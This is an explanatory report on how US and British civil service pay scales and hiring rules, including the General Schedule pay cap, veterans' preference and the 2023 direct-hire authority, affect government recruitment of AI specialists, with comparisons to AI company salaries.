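# Civil service pay scales and special hiring authorities for recruiting AI talent

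## How governments set pay and hire staff

A civil service pay scale is a published table that sets what a government pays for each job. The salary usually depends on the job's grade, and the hiring manager has little room to negotiate. Separate hiring rules determine who may apply, how an agency must compare applicants and whom it may choose. A special hiring authority is a legal permission to set aside some of those rules for certain jobs.

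Pay tables and hiring rules have made it harder for governments to recruit AI specialists to test new models, regulate the companies that build them, or use AI in public services. These specialists can earn far more in industry, and a company can make an offer while a government office is still sorting applications. The US AI testing center, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) both belong to civil services whose ordinary rules long predate their work.

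### The General Schedule

The main US federal salary table is the General Schedule (GS), overseen by the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring and pay rules. It covers about 1.5 million white-collar employees, according to OPM's overview, *General Schedule*. The table has 15 grades, GS-1 to GS-15, each with 10 steps.

An agency assigns a grade to each job based on the difficulty and responsibility of its duties and the qualifications it requires, using official standards for the occupation. According to U.S. Marine Corps guidance on federal pay, the aim is similar pay for similar work. An applicant's credentials then determine which grades they qualify for. A bachelor's degree typically qualifies someone for GS-5 and a master's for GS-9. In OPM's *Salary Table 2026-SF*, which covers San Francisco and San Jose, a GS-9 job starts at $77,161. A new graduate with a master's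 degree in machine learning who enters at that grade would normally start at that salary, even with a higher offer from a nearby company.

Within a grade, each step is worth about 3 percent of salary. Employees whose work is acceptable wait one year at each of steps 1 to 3, two years at each of steps 4 to 6 and three years at each of steps 7 to 9, so moving from step 1 to step 10 takes 18 years. An outstanding rating can earn an extra step, at most once a year. New staff usually begin at step 1, although an agency may start someone higher if it has a special need or the candidate has superior qualifications. Promotion to the next grade generally takes at least a year. Employees have to compete for any grade above the highest one promised in the original job announcement.

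Locality pay adds a percentage to base salary, depending on where the job is. The percentage reflects surveys of what non-federal employers in the area pay. OPM's *January 2026 Pay Schedules* (2026) lists 58 locality areas, with rates from 17.06 percent to 46.34 percent and the San Francisco area highest. The adjustment is poorly targeted for technical hiring because it varies by place and not by occupation, so an archivist and a machine-learning engineer in the same city receive the same percentage.

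### What the pay cap does in an expensive city

Federal law limits base salary plus locality pay to the rate for level IV of the Executive Schedule, the pay scale for senior political appointees. In 2026 that rate is $197,200. The table below shows the effect at GS-15 in San Francisco. It starts from the base rates in OPM's *Salary Table 2026-GS*, adds locality pay of 46.34 percent, and applies the cap.

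| GS-15 step | Base salary | With locality pay, before the cap | Salary paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $126,384 | $184,950 | $184,950 |
| 2 | $130,597 | $191,116 | $191,116 |
| 3 | $134,810 | $197,281 | $197,200 |
| 6 | $147,449 | $215,777 | $197,200 |
| 10 | $164,301 | $240,438 | $197,200 |

For a GS-15 at step 10 in San Francisco, the cap removes about $43,000, or 18 percent of the salary that the formula would otherwise produce. A GS-15 who starts there at step 1 reaches the cap after two years, at step 3, and the remaining 16 years of step increases add nothing. A GS-14 at step 9 or 10 also earns the capped salary of $197,200, so promotion to GS-15 adds responsibility but no pay. The cap has no effect in areas with the lowest locality rate, 17.06 percent, where the highest GS-15 salary is about $192,300. It therefore reduces salaries most in the places where agencies face the most competition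 for technical staff.

The president and Congress can raise the whole pay table each January. The latest increase, in January 2026, was 1.0 percent, and locality percentages did not change. In principle, raises follow a formula under the Federal Employees Pay Comparability Act of 1990, which aimed to narrow the gap between federal and non-federal pay in each area. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the government has not met that goal since 1994, the law's first year in operation, because presidents, Congress or both have set smaller raises than the formula called for.

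They seem likely to do so again. On August 26, 2026, President Trump announced a freeze on base and locality rates for 2027, with a 3.8 percent raise for law enforcement personnel only, according to OPM's *2027 Special Rates for Certain Law Enforcement Personnel*. Without his plan, locality pay would have risen by an average of 20.6 percent on top of a 3.1 percent general increase, according to FEDmanager's *President Trump Proposes 2027 Federal Pay Freeze, 3.8% Raise for Law Enforcement*. The White House put the saving on locality pay at $26 billion, the trade news site MeriTalk reported. Congress can override the freeze through the budget, and in November federal unions were asking Congress for a 3.8 percent raise for everyone, according to Wagner (2026), *Unions call for 3.8% pay raise as part of funding deal*.

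### Competitive hiring, step by step

Most federal civilian jobs are in the competitive service, which agencies fill through an examination open to all applicants. The examination can be a written test or a scored review of education and experience. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Hiring Process for Positions in the Competitive Civil Service* (2025) counted about 1.2 million people in these jobs in September 2024. The excepted service covers jobs that law or regulation exempts from this procedure, and top managers belong to a separate Senior Executive Service.

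The agency begins with a job analysis, in which it lists the tasks of the post and the skills they require, or confirms that an existing list still holds. It then posts a public notice on USAJOBS, the federal jobs website. The notice must state the duties, starting pay, qualifications, closing date and basis for rating applicants. The Merit Hiring Plan, a set of changes that the Trump administration issued in May 2025, added four essay questions for jobs at GS-5 and above. One is about how the applicant would help advance the president's executive orders and policy priorities.

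After the job announcement closes, human resources staff first check whether applicants meet the legal eligibility requirements, chiefly citizenship and age. They then check whether applicants have the minimum education or experience that OPM requires for the occupation. Only applicants who pass both checks are rated.

Rating has been the weakest part of the system for technical jobs. Until 2025, many agencies ranked applicants mainly on questionnaires in which they scored their own proficiency, often from one to five, so a novice who was confident could outrank an expert who was careful. The Chance to Compete Act of 2024 and the Merit Hiring Plan ended ranking by self-ratings, unless OPM gives special permission, and required at least one technical or alternative assessment in every competitive hire. Only about 20 percent of positions used competency-based assessments in fiscal year 2024,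 according to the baseline in OPM's *FY 2026-2027 Agency Priority Goals*, and the target for 2027 is 100 percent.

Veterans' preference gives eligible veterans, and some of their relatives, a legal advantage in federal hiring. OPM's *Merit Hiring Rule of Many and Three Considerations* (2025) explains how it works under the current ranking method, the "rule of many", which agencies had to adopt fully by March 2026. The agency gives each applicant a numerical score and adds 5 or 10 points to the passing scores of those with preference. Veterans with a disability rating of 10 percent or more then move to the top of the list regardless of score, except for scientific and professional jobs at GS-9 and above. That exception covers many computer science research jobs, though the extra points still count there.

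The agency sends the hiring manager a certificate, which lists only the top names among those who passed. It must decide in advance where the list will stop. It can use a cut-off score based on the assessment, a cut-off that keeps numbers manageable, a fixed number of names or a fixed percentage. Under the old "rule of three", the manager could choose only among the top three.

OPM's training example shows how much the order of candidates still matters. An agency is filling three program analyst jobs at GS-11, with a cut-off score of 95. The manager receives a list of six names. A disabled veteran with 94 is first, despite scoring below the cut-off. A preference holder and a non-veteran, both with 96, are next, followed by two veterans and a non-veteran, all with 95. The manager hires the first three. To give the third job to the non-veteran in sixth place instead, the manager would have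 needed a "pass-over" for each of the two veterans with the same score. A pass-over is a written case that usually has to rest on qualifications, conduct or medical grounds, and in some cases it needs OPM's approval. A manager may also stop considering someone who has already had genuine consideration for three appointments to the same job, but this is of little use to an agency hiring a single expert in model evaluation rather than many accountants.

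After interviews and reference checks, the agency makes a tentative offer and starts a background investigation. How thorough the investigation is depends on how much damage someone in the job could do and whether the work involves classified information, which also requires a security clearance. The agency then makes an official offer and sets a start date. An investigation for access to top-secret material can take months, and a recruit who cannot start on an interim clearance has to wait.

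### How long it takes

The average federal hire took 87 days in 2026, according to *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, in which OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, urged agencies to use AI in recruitment. OPM measures time to hire from when a manager validates the need for a hire to the new employee's first day, according to its *Time-to-Hire data*. Its target is 80 days.

Hiring had slowed before that, to an average of 101.2 days in fiscal year 2023, four days longer than in 2021, according to FEDmanager's *Dashboard Gives Insight into Federal Government Hiring Timelines*. OPM gives 101 days for 2024. A fall of two weeks since then would be a real improvement, but some of it may come from a change in who was being hired, because a hiring freeze stopped recruitment for most of 2025 outside areas such as immigration enforcement, national security and public safety. Comparisons with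 older figures are even less reliable. Federal Times' *OPM's hiring time measurement makes room for innovation* (2020) gives averages of 105.8 days for 2016 and 2017, but reports that OPM later widened its count from vacancies on USAJOBS to every vacancy filled. The average therefore mixes competitive hires with hires that skipped parts of the procedure.

The closest available breakdown of hiring time is a plan, OPM's older *Hiring Elements End-to-End Hiring Roadmap*, which divides the 80 days into maximum times for each step. Preparing the job, advertising it and collecting applications takes 20 days. Human resources staff then have 16 days to evaluate applicants and issue the list, and the manager has 15 to interview and choose. The last 29 days, more than a third of the total, come after the choice and cover offers, the start of the background investigation and the recruit's notice period.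 An exemption from rating and ranking, such as the one OPM's *Direct Hire Authority* describes, can therefore at best shorten the middle of the process.

Data on how long each step takes are much scarcer. The Federation of American Scientists' *Hiring Process Map Permitting Workforce* (2024) found no public data on how long it takes to classify a job, or on how often candidates turn down offers and how much delay that causes. Both gaps matter for AI posts. The roadmap allows one day to review the position description, which is plausible for an accountant but much less so for a job the agency has never had before. Candidates with the most outside offers are presumably the most likely to withdraw during a three-month wait.

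### The British counterpart

Below the top ranks, British departments share a rough ladder of grades, from Administrative Officer through Executive Officer and its higher variants to Grade 7 and Grade 6. Each department sets its own pay ranges within annual limits from the center of government, so Britain has no single table like the General Schedule, and two people at Grade 7 in different departments can earn different salaries for similar work. The Senior Civil Service, above Grade 6, runs from deputy director to permanent secretary, the official who heads a department. Its pay ranges apply across government.

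British law on civil service hiring is much shorter than American law. The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires civil servants to be selected on merit through fair and open competition. The Civil Service Commission, an independent regulator, turns that requirement into recruitment principles and checks whether departments follow them. A department advertises the job, a panel assesses candidates against published criteria and ranks those who pass by merit, and the job goes to the top candidate. Military service adds no points to a candidate's score. The Commission also defines the exceptions that let departments appoint people without a competition, and AISI has used one of them.

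### Why the rules exist

Both systems grew out of a reaction against patronage. In nineteenth-century Washington, federal jobs went largely to people with party or personal connections, under what was known as the spoils system. In 1881 a disappointed office-seeker shot President Garfield, and two years later Congress passed the Pendleton Act, which created the competitive service. Britain had started earlier, with the Northcote–Trevelyan report of 1854, which recommended examinations in place of personal favor. Public notice, scoring and ranked lists make it harder for a manager to hire a friend, but also harder to hire an engineer the manager already knows to be the best in the field. It is hard to write a rule that separates the two cases, because in both the manager is sure of the choice before the competition opens.

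Even the competitive process does not fully protect hiring from political influence. Asking applicants for an essay on how they would advance the president's policies is hard to reconcile with a procedure that Congress designed to keep political loyalty out of hiring, even if an agency never scores the answers.

Congress made pay uniform to stop agencies from paying different salaries for the same work. It introduced job classification in 1923, and the present General Schedule dates from 1949. A common pay table also lets the president and Congress control the pay of 1.5 million people with a few percentages, which is how a single letter in August 2026 could stop $26 billion in raises. A supplement for AI specialists weakens both equal pay and central control a little, because it pays one employee more than a colleague at the same grade and gives employees in every other shortage occupation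 a precedent to cite. When an agency hires without ranking applicants, those it rejects, including veterans, have no scored list to show whether it passed over someone better.

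## The pay gap between government and AI companies

In 2026 a General Schedule employee can earn at most $197,200 in salary. How far that falls short of what an AI company pays depends partly on arithmetic. A pay gap is the difference between two salaries divided by one of them, and the choice of divisor can triple the result. If P is private pay and G is government pay, the two formulas are:

- gap as a share of government pay: (P − G)/G
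- gap as a share of private pay: (P − G)/P

Suppose an AI company offers $600,000 to an engineer who would earn the capped salary of $197,200 in government, a difference of $402,800. An agency would have to raise its salary by 204 percent to match the offer, while an engineer who left the company for the agency would take a 67 percent pay cut.

When the gap is small, it hardly matters which salary is used as the base for the percentage. A salary of $110,000 is 10 percent above one of $100,000, and $100,000 is 9 percent below $110,000. The two percentages diverge as the gap grows, because a pay cut cannot exceed 100 percent, while the raise needed to match an offer has no upper limit. Dividing a gap measured against government pay by one plus itself gives the equivalent pay cut, so a 204 percent gap is a 67 percent pay cut (2.04/3.04 = 0.67).

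### Comparing jobs

Official estimates of the federal pay gap differ in what they compare. The Congressional Research Service's *Comparing Compensation for Federal and Private-Sector Workers* distinguishes "jobs analysis", which compares similar jobs in different sectors, from the "human capital" approach, which compares workers with similar education, experience and other traits.

The Federal Salary Council, which advises the government on locality pay, compares pay by job in *Level of Comparability Payments for January 2026* (2025). Its estimates begin with two Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys. The larger survey gives the average salary for each occupation in each area but does not show how senior the workers are. The smaller one records the level of work. The bureau uses it to estimate how much pay rises with each grade, then applies that estimate to the averages from the larger survey.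 This gives a predicted salary for, say, a computer scientist working at GS-13 level in Seattle. OPM staff then average the predictions for each area, giving the most weight to the jobs and grades in which the government employs the most people.

In March 2024, the latest date with results, employers outside the federal government paid $156.57 for every $100 of base General Schedule pay for the same level of work. Locality pay raised the federal $100 to $125.54, which left a gap of 24.72 percent, or (156.57 − 125.54)/125.54. The legal target is 5 percent.

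The Council divides the pay gap by government pay, so its figure of 24.72 percent means that federal employees earn 19.8 percent less than others, not 24.72 percent less. Journalists and politicians often misstate the gap. In 2023, when the Council's figure was 27.54 percent, MeriTalk reported that federal employees earned "27.54 percent less" than private sector workers in similar jobs, but the correct figure was 21.6 percent. According to My Federal Retirement, the sponsors of a 2026 bill for a 4.1 percent raise cited the Council when they claimed that federal employees earned roughly 27 percent less.

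The gap is widest in the San Francisco area, where many AI companies have offices. Before locality pay, it was 106.62 percent there, compared with 36.06 percent in areas without their own locality rate. San Francisco's current locality rate of 46.34 percent would reduce the San Francisco gap to about 41 percent. The gap also tends to grow with seniority. In the Washington area, non-federal employers paid an average of $290,514 for work at the GS-15 level, which is 98 percent more than the base federal salary and 47 percent more than the 2026 pay cap. Most of those employers are outside the AI industry, so a senior federal lawyer or economist can also face a large gap.

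Some of the figures behind these averages are hard to believe. The Council put non-federal pay in Washington at $193,546 for GS-13 work and $193,549 for GS-14 work, a difference of $3 a year for a full grade of extra responsibility. In Dothan, Alabama, one odd salary estimate for GS-13 work raised the measured gap from 31 percent to 79 percent in a single year, and the Council declined to give the area its own locality rate on that basis. The model also assumes that a higher grade adds the same proportion to pay everywhere. If seniority raises pay by a larger proportion in San Francisco than in Alabama, the model will understate senior pay in San Francisco.

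The Trump administration has rejected the method. Each year the Council reports to the President's Pay Agent, a panel of the labor secretary and the directors of OPM and the White House budget office. In its *Report on Locality-Based Comparability Payments for the General Schedule* (2025), the Pay Agent argued that the method produces implausible results and cannot show the market rate for any particular occupation. It recommended comparing total compensation, including health insurance and pensions, and setting different pay ranges for different occupations.

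The Biden administration's President's Pay Agent had shared the worry about occupations but still concluded that the overall gap was substantial and growing. Its conclusion fits the evidence better. A flawed average is a good reason to measure occupations separately, but it does not show that the gap is small. GAO reviewed separate rates for major occupational groups, among other alternatives, in 2025. These rates would cost more, and officials told GAO that they largely did not know how much. They would probably help AI hiring more than a higher locality rate would, since they could raise computer scientists' pay without raising everyone else's.

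### Comparing workers

The Congressional Budget Office's *Comparing the Compensation of Federal and Private-Sector Employees in 2022* (2024) compares federal civilian employees with private-sector employees at firms of at least 1,000 people. It covers hourly wages and the hourly cost of benefits such as pensions, health insurance and paid leave, and adjusts for education, occupation, years of work experience, location, veteran status and demographic traits. In the table below, a minus sign means that federal workers received less.

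| Highest education | Federal wage per hour | Private wage per hour | Difference in wages | Difference in total compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school or less | $33.90 | $28.90 | +17% | +40% |
| Some college | $37.20 | $33.10 | +12% | +38% |
| Bachelor's degree | $45.40 | $50.60 | −10% | +5% |
| Master's degree | $51.40 | $61.80 | −17% | −4% |
| Professional degree or doctorate | $62.30 | $87.40 | −29% | −22% |
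| All levels | $45.20 | $50.30 | −10% | +5% |

Across all education levels, federal workers earned 10 percent less in wages than private-sector workers but 5 percent more in total compensation. The row for doctorates and professional degrees is the most relevant to AI hiring. Benefits at that level cost about $35 an hour in both sectors, so they did not narrow the wage gap. Federal workers with these degrees received $24.90 an hour less in total compensation, or about $52,000 less over a working year of 2,080 hours.

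The averages also hide how much the gap varies among workers. Among those with a bachelor's degree, median pay was higher in the federal government than in the private sector, but average pay was lower because a minority of very well-paid private employees raised the private average. Federal pay is compressed, meaning that the difference between low and high earners is smaller than in the private sector, especially among people with doctorates and professional degrees. The Budget Office suggests that this may be because federal pay rules limit top salaries and make it hard to reward the best performers. An agency may therefore offer competitive pay for an average programmer but not for an exceptional one.

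Federal wages have fallen relative to private wages. Between 2011 and 2015, federal workers with a bachelor's degree earned 5 percent more in wages than similar private workers, but by 2022 they earned 10 percent less. The Congressional Budget Office attributes most of the overall decline to annual federal raises that were smaller than private wage growth.

The study has two limitations for comparing AI pay. It leaves out stock options, which are a minor benefit for most of the workforce but a large part of pay at an AI company. Its sample also includes only 1,155 federal workers. About a tenth of them would hold a doctorate or professional degree, so the estimate for that group is probably based on little more than a hundred people, including doctors and lawyers.

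### Why the official figures disagree

The Council's 24.72 percent gap is a percentage of federal pay, while the Budget Office's 10 percent is a percentage of private pay. Measured against private pay, the Council's gap is 19.8 percent, which removes about a third of the difference between the two estimates. Some of the remaining difference arises because the Council considers only General Schedule jobs, about 60 percent of the federal workforce, and compares them with employers of every size. The two estimates are also two years apart.

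The remaining difference reflects a dispute about how to match federal and private workers fairly. Federal workers may reach senior positions sooner than private workers. If so, a comparison by grade matches a federal employee with a more experienced private employee and exaggerates the pay gap. The Budget Office raises this objection to job matching, citing a 2002 draft paper on inflated federal job titles.

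Matching people has the opposite weakness, because two computer scientists with the same degree and ten years of experience look identical in the data even if only one could get a job at a leading AI company. The Budget Office acknowledges that it could not adjust for ability, motivation or effort. If the government has already lost its strongest candidates to industry, part of the measured pay gap reflects differences between the workers in each sector.

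The Council's question is closer to what an agency recruiting AI specialists needs to know, because the agency has a particular job to fill. The Budget Office's study better shows how much a pension and paid leave add to compensation. Neither comparison was designed to estimate pay in an occupation where a few companies compete for a small number of people.

### What AI companies advertise

Job advertisements give a more direct measure. The private salaries in the next table come from the salary ranges in three 2026 advertisements from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

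The closest match for a junior engineer is a research post that Anthropic was advertising in January 2026 at $315,000 to $340,000. Anthropic asked for a bachelor's degree or equivalent and some familiarity with AI safety research. The table compares the bottom of that range with the $77,161 that a GS-9 employee earns at step 1 in San Francisco. For a senior research engineer, it uses the $350,000 in Anthropic's *Research Engineer (Senior Staff+), Safeguards Labs* (2026). For a leading researcher, it uses the top of the $350,000 to $850,000 range in Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Knowledge Foundations* (2026). The midpoint of that range is $600,000, so the earlier example was realistic. The federal salary for both senior posts is the pay cap.

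| Recruit | Advertised salary (P) | Federal salary (G) | Gap as a share of G | Gap as a share of P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior engineer | $315,000 | $77,161 | 308% | 76% |
| Senior research engineer | $350,000 | $197,200 | 77% | 44% |
| Leading researcher | $850,000 | $197,200 | 331% | 77% |

The junior gap is about as large as the gap for a leading researcher because General Schedule pay starts so low. It is the least certain figure in the table. Many new graduates could not get the $315,000 job, and other companies pay beginners much less. On Fast AI Jobs, the job board that carried the Safeguards Labs advertisement, the salaries disclosed for 92 research engineer jobs ranged from $100,000 to $500,000, with a median of $300,000. At a private salary of $100,000, the junior gap shrinks to 30 percent of government pay, or 23 percent of private pay. An agency could plausibly make up that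 difference with a higher starting step or a bonus.

The senior figure is more likely too low than too high. Inference Jobs' *Anthropic AI Research & Engineering Salaries* averaged the salary ranges in Anthropic's job advertisements and found a range of $317,200 to $423,100 for senior roles. At the upper figure, the gap is 115 percent of government pay.

An advertised range is still only a rough guide to what people earn. A company may hire mostly near the bottom of the range and keep the top for one or two candidates. It may also negotiate privately with its most sought-after researchers and never advertise their salaries. All three salaries in the table come from one company in an expensive city, so they represent the top of the market.

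The federal salary cap is a benchmark for ordinary federal employment, but it does not apply to every government evaluator because some agencies have their own pay systems, including NIST, which houses the US testing center. For General Schedule staff, the planned 2027 freeze would keep pay flat for another year, while companies could still raise theirs.

### Shares and very large offers

Salary is often the smaller part of pay at a leading AI company. Fortune (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI's stock-based compensation averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across a staff of about 4,000. That average, which excludes salary, is 7.6 times the federal pay cap.

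In August 2025 OpenAI also gave members of its research and engineering teams one-time bonuses, some worth several million dollars each, according to CTech, which again cited the Journal. A single payment can distort a comparison of annual pay, so it makes sense to spread it over the time a person is likely to stay. A $2 million bonus adds $500,000 a year for someone who stays four years.

Very few people receive this much. OpenAI has about one employee for every 375 on the General Schedule, and only some of its technical employees received the multimillion-dollar bonuses. A few very large grants can also raise the $1.5 million average far above what a typical employee receives. OpenAI is an outlier even among technology companies. The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee* put the average at about 34 times what major technology companies typically paid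 before going public. By that ratio, a more typical company would have granted about $44,000 per employee.

Shares also carry risks that a salary does not. An employee of a private company may be unable to sell them, and their value can fall before a sale becomes possible. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October for a planned stock market listing, stated that there had been no public market for its class A shares. In February Fortune reported plans for OpenAI to list later in 2026, but by late October observers expected the listing in 2027, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, a newsletter on the industry. A cautious employee would value their shares at less than the stated amount, particularly if most of their savings depend on the same company.

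But even if the shares became worthless, an engineer on the lowest Anthropic salary in the table would still earn 60 percent more than the best-paid General Schedule employee. That salary exceeds the federal cap by $117,800.

### Pensions, job security and computing power

Salary comparisons leave out the other benefits of federal employment, of which the pension is usually the most valuable. The federal government provides both a traditional pension and a retirement savings plan, and it subsidizes health insurance for qualified retirees. Many large private employers have dropped traditional pensions, and retiree health coverage has become much less common.

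These benefits are worth less to a typical AI recruit than to a career civil servant. An employee needs five years of service to qualify for the pension, so someone who comes for two years to test AI models leaves without one. The Congressional Budget Office found that most people who leave with five to ten years of service take a refund of their contributions instead of a future pension. It cites research in which workers were willing to pay only a small part of the cost of a pension increase. An engineer with student debt or San Francisco rent may reasonably prefer cash now.

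Job security adds little to the value of a federal job, at least for this group. In 2022 federal workers spent 0.6 percent of the year unemployed after losing a job, compared with 1.3 percent for similar private workers. The Budget Office cites estimates that workers would pay about $1.50 to avoid an expected loss of $1 from unemployment, so the difference of 0.7 percentage points is worth about 1 percent of pay. Among people with a doctorate or professional degree, the figure was 0.4 percent in both sectors.

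Job security is worth more in a recession. In 2010 the figures for all workers were 1.7 percent in the federal government and 5.0 percent in the private sector. If investment in AI collapsed, a government job could look much better than it does now. But new federal employees generally cannot appeal a dismissal during a probationary period of one or two years, and the 2022 figures predate the Trump administration's cuts to the federal workforce.

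Access to computing power may matter as much to a machine-learning researcher as any of these benefits, but pay surveys do not include it. Training or testing a large model can require thousands of specialized chips. Researchers at a company that owns them can try ideas that others cannot and work on models before their release, and much of their later career depends on the results. An agency that pays well but has little computing power may therefore still lose candidates. With a good cluster and early access to several companies' models, an agency can offer work that no single company can. Nobody has put a dollar value on this access, and the value would differ greatly between someone who trains models and someone who writes testing standards.

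### Which employer to compare with

A government evaluator's pay should be compared with the pay in the job they would otherwise take, which depends on the work they do. Someone who tests the newest models for dangerous abilities has skills that leading AI companies hire for, as the Safeguards Labs advertisement suggests. For that person, the senior-level gap of 77 percent, which excludes shares, is realistic.

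Other staff at the same office have different job markets. A security engineer who protects its computers could work for an ordinary software firm, which would pay a good salary but grant far fewer shares than OpenAI. A statistician who designs tests might prefer a university, where the freedom to choose research topics and publish may matter more than salary. Nonprofits that evaluate AI models do some of the work most similar to the government's. They have no statutory pay table but depend on donors or contracts, so they may pay more or less than an agency. For candidates considering a university or nonprofit, a large raise may matter less than quick hiring, interesting work or permission to publish.

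Even official estimates of the pay gap depend on which employers are compared. When the Budget Office stopped adjusting for employer size, the average shortfall in federal wages fell from 10 percent to 4 percent, because small firms pay less than large ones.

If a candidate has several possible outside jobs, an agency can estimate their expected outside salary by weighting each job's salary by the chance that they would get it. Suppose a candidate would earn $350,000 at a leading AI company and $180,000 elsewhere. The lower figure is close to the Budget Office's 2022 average for private workers with doctorates or professional degrees. With a 20 percent chance of getting the AI company job, the candidate's expected outside salary is 0.2 × $350,000 + 0.8 × $180,000, or $214,000, which is 9 percent above the federal pay cap. With an 80 percent chance, it is $316,000, or 60 percent above the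 cap.

The probabilities are invented, but an agency could estimate them by asking candidates who decline an offer where they are going instead and what they will earn. It would then know which posts need extra money. Without that information, an agency that bases everyone's pay on AI-company salaries will overpay staff who had no such offer, and one that uses a government-wide average will keep losing the few who did.

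## Direct-hire authority in the United States

Direct-hire authority lets a federal agency appoint any qualified applicant to a competitive-service job without rating and ranking candidates or applying veterans' preference. Congress created the main version in the Homeland Security Act of 2002. The Office of Personnel Management has since approved it for nurses, veterinarians, cybersecurity staff and, from December 2023, AI specialists.

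Direct hire was already common before the AI authority. The Merit Systems Protection Board, a federal agency that studies the civil service, reported in *Direct-Hire Authority Under 5 U.S.C. § 3304* (2021) that direct hires of all kinds grew from an average of 4 percent of competitive-service hires in fiscal years 2003–2008 to 27 percent in 2018. Appointments under the 2002 law made up only about 6 percent of competitive hires. Most other direct hires came through separate powers Congress had given the Defense Department.

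### The legal test

OPM can grant direct-hire authority if there is a severe shortage of candidates or a critical hiring need. An agency that claims a shortage must document it for each occupation, grade and location, usually with evidence less than a year old. It might count the qualified applicants for recent vacancies and the candidates who turned down offers, or show that recruitment bonuses and special salary rates did not end the shortage. An agency that claims a critical need must identify the event behind it, such as a new law, a presidential directive or an emergency. It must also estimate how long the need will last and explain why other hiring authorities would not meet it.

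OPM can act on an agency's request or on its own initiative, and it can approve direct hire for one agency or for the whole government. Agencies do not have to prove the need again before using a governmentwide authority. For jobs in the federal information technology (IT) series, agency heads can determine the need themselves. An agency that classifies an AI engineer as an IT specialist may therefore not need OPM's AI authority.

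### What direct hire leaves in place

An agency using direct-hire authority must still advertise the job on USAJOBS and can consider only people who apply while the announcement is open. It must confirm that the person it chooses meets the minimum qualifications, and it must give priority to qualified federal employees who have lost their jobs. Direct hires undergo the same background investigation and receive the same General Schedule salary as other recruits, and most serve the same one-year probationary period. A direct hire who started in mid-2024 was still on probation when agencies dismissed many recent hires in early 2025.

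Suppose an agency manager meets a promising machine-learning engineer at a conference. The agency posts the job, the engineer applies, and human resources staff confirm that the engineer is qualified. Under direct-hire authority, the manager can then make an offer without waiting for a ranked list of candidates or writing a justification for passing over a veteran.

OPM views direct hire more narrowly than this example suggests. It told the Board that agencies should assess applicants in the order they applied and select qualified people in roughly the same order. If another qualified person had applied two days before the engineer, the agency should normally hire the earlier applicant. OPM reasons that an agency facing a real shortage or emergency should take qualified people as it finds them, and that following the order of application stops managers from using direct hire to avoid hiring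 veterans.

Many agencies don't seem to follow OPM's rule that they hire qualified applicants in the order they apply. When the Board surveyed the human resources chiefs of 19 agencies in 2019, 18 said direct hire helped them hire people they had actively recruited, and 15 said it helped them hire the most qualified candidates. Some managers may never have seen the rule, because the Board found it in OPM's approval letters and a 2018 memo but not in the law, the regulations or the main hiring handbook. To address the concern about quality, OPM recommends choosing a passing score high enough that anyone above it would be a good choice. That is sensible for an established occupation, but an agency hiring its first model evaluator may have no reliable test on which to set a score.

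Since 2026, agencies have also had to test direct-hire applicants more carefully. OPM's *Guidance on Use of Hiring Assessments when Utilizing Direct Hire Authority* (2026) told agencies to align their assessments with the Chance to Compete Act. OPM's *Guidance on the Use of Self-Reported Assessments*, issued the same day, barred agencies from using self-ratings to rate or rank direct-hire applicants, with limited exceptions. In the Board's survey, 13 of the 19 agencies had filled these jobs using occupational questionnaires, which often rely on self-ratings. Better tests should improve the choice of recruits, but designing and running them uses up some of the time that direct hire saves. Ordinary hiring has meanwhile become more flexible under the rule of many, so the two routes now differ less than they did in 2023.

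### The AI authority of December 2023

President Biden's executive order on AI, signed in October 2023, called for a "talent surge" to bring AI specialists into government. OPM responded on December 29 with a governmentwide direct-hire authority based on a critical hiring need. The same memo allowed temporary Schedule A appointments for staff who would help carry out the order. The direct-hire authority covers four occupations at grades GS-9 to GS-15:

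- information technology specialist (series 2210)
- computer scientist working on AI (series 1550)
- computer engineer working on AI (series 0854)
- management and program analyst (series 0343)

The direct-hire authority for AI positions covers grades up to GS-15, according to OPM's list of current authorities, so it also applies to senior specialists. Government Executive's *OPM authorizes hiring flexibilities for AI* gave the highest grade as GS-13.

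The "program analyst" category covers only jobs that involve designing and developing systems that use machine learning and that require the technical skills OPM has identified for AI work. An analyst who only drafts AI regulations would not qualify. It is less clear whether someone who tests a company's model without building one would qualify, but an agency could avoid the problem by hiring that person as a computer scientist. Data scientists and operations researchers come under a separate authority, which covers science and engineering jobs starting at GS-11.

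The AI authority runs until December 31, 2028, unless OPM ends it sooner. OPM can ask agencies how they are using it and periodically reviews whether it is still justified. If an agency sends a written offer by the final day, it can complete the appointment afterwards.

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but the hiring authority appears to have survived. In August 2026 OPM still listed it with the 2028 end date and described the jobs as supporting the revoked order. The authority's legal basis is the 2002 law and OPM's finding of a critical need. OPM cited the order to justify that finding, so the revocation gives OPM grounds to withdraw the authority but does not by itself cancel it. A cautious agency could rely instead on its head's power over IT jobs or on the science and engineering authority, which also runs through 2028.

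### Who joined in the talent surge

OPM (2024) reported in November that the surge had brought in more than 250 "AI practitioners" over the previous year. The most detailed account of how they were hired covers only the first five months. It is *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024), a report by the AI and Tech Talent Task Force, the White House group that coordinated the surge. Three of the four hiring routes were existing technology programs. The U.S. Digital Service employed senior technologists to help agencies improve public services. The Presidential Innovation Fellows program placed senior specialists in agencies for a year, and the U.S. Digital Corps offered early-career recruits a two-year fellowship leading to a permanent job.

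| Route | Increase in AI applicants | Hires, October 30, 2023 to March 31, 2024 | Planned hires, April to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Digital Service | 2,325% | 1 | 7 |
| Presidential Innovation Fellows | 604% | 21 | 13 |
| U.S. Digital Corps | 176% | 0 | 52 |
| Hiring by individual agencies | about 200% | more than 150 | not given |
| Total | about 288% | more than 172 | more than 72 |

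Individual agencies made nearly nine in ten of the early hires and reported their own numbers. The count covered "AI and AI-enabling" roles, which included lawyers, product managers and technical recruiters as well as engineers, so only some of the people hired could build or test a model.

The Task Force said that about 30 percent of job announcements for these roles had used direct hire. It did not report how many recruits came through those announcements, and a single announcement can fill many jobs or none. Its main example was the AI Corps at the Department of Homeland Security, which was using direct hire to recruit fifty technologists for work such as border security and cyber defense. The Task Force called this one of the most successful uses of the authority, although the program was still recruiting.

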